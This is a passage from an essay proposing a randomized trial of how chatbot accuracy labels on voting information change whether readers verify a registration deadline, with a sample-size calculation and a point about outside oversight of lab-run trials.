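An accurate format can still mislead, so publishers should test it on readers before adopting it. Asking readers which version they prefer is not enough, because the format they prefer may not change what they do.

A tester could evaluate the voting box by randomly assigning people to see the box, "86% accurate" or a general warning. Everyone would then see a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline, which would be wrong for some of them. The tester would record whether people check the deadline on an official site and whether they end up with the right date. To help explain the results, the tester would also ask people how many of 1,000 answers could mislead a voter and whether the figures apply to the chatbot they use.

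Such a trial would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two formats at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group should be about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who check the deadline in the two groups. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, each group needs about 380 people. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, it needs about 1,530. Shown to millions of users, even the smaller effect would be worth having.

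A lab could run this experiment inside its own product, with real questions and far more people. But the lab would have a reason to prefer whichever format kept people using the chatbot most, so someone outside the company should choose the measure of success before the trial starts. If the box makes people verify every trivial answer, it takes up their time and prevents little harm, so the trial should include some low-stakes questions on which the best result is that people don't check.
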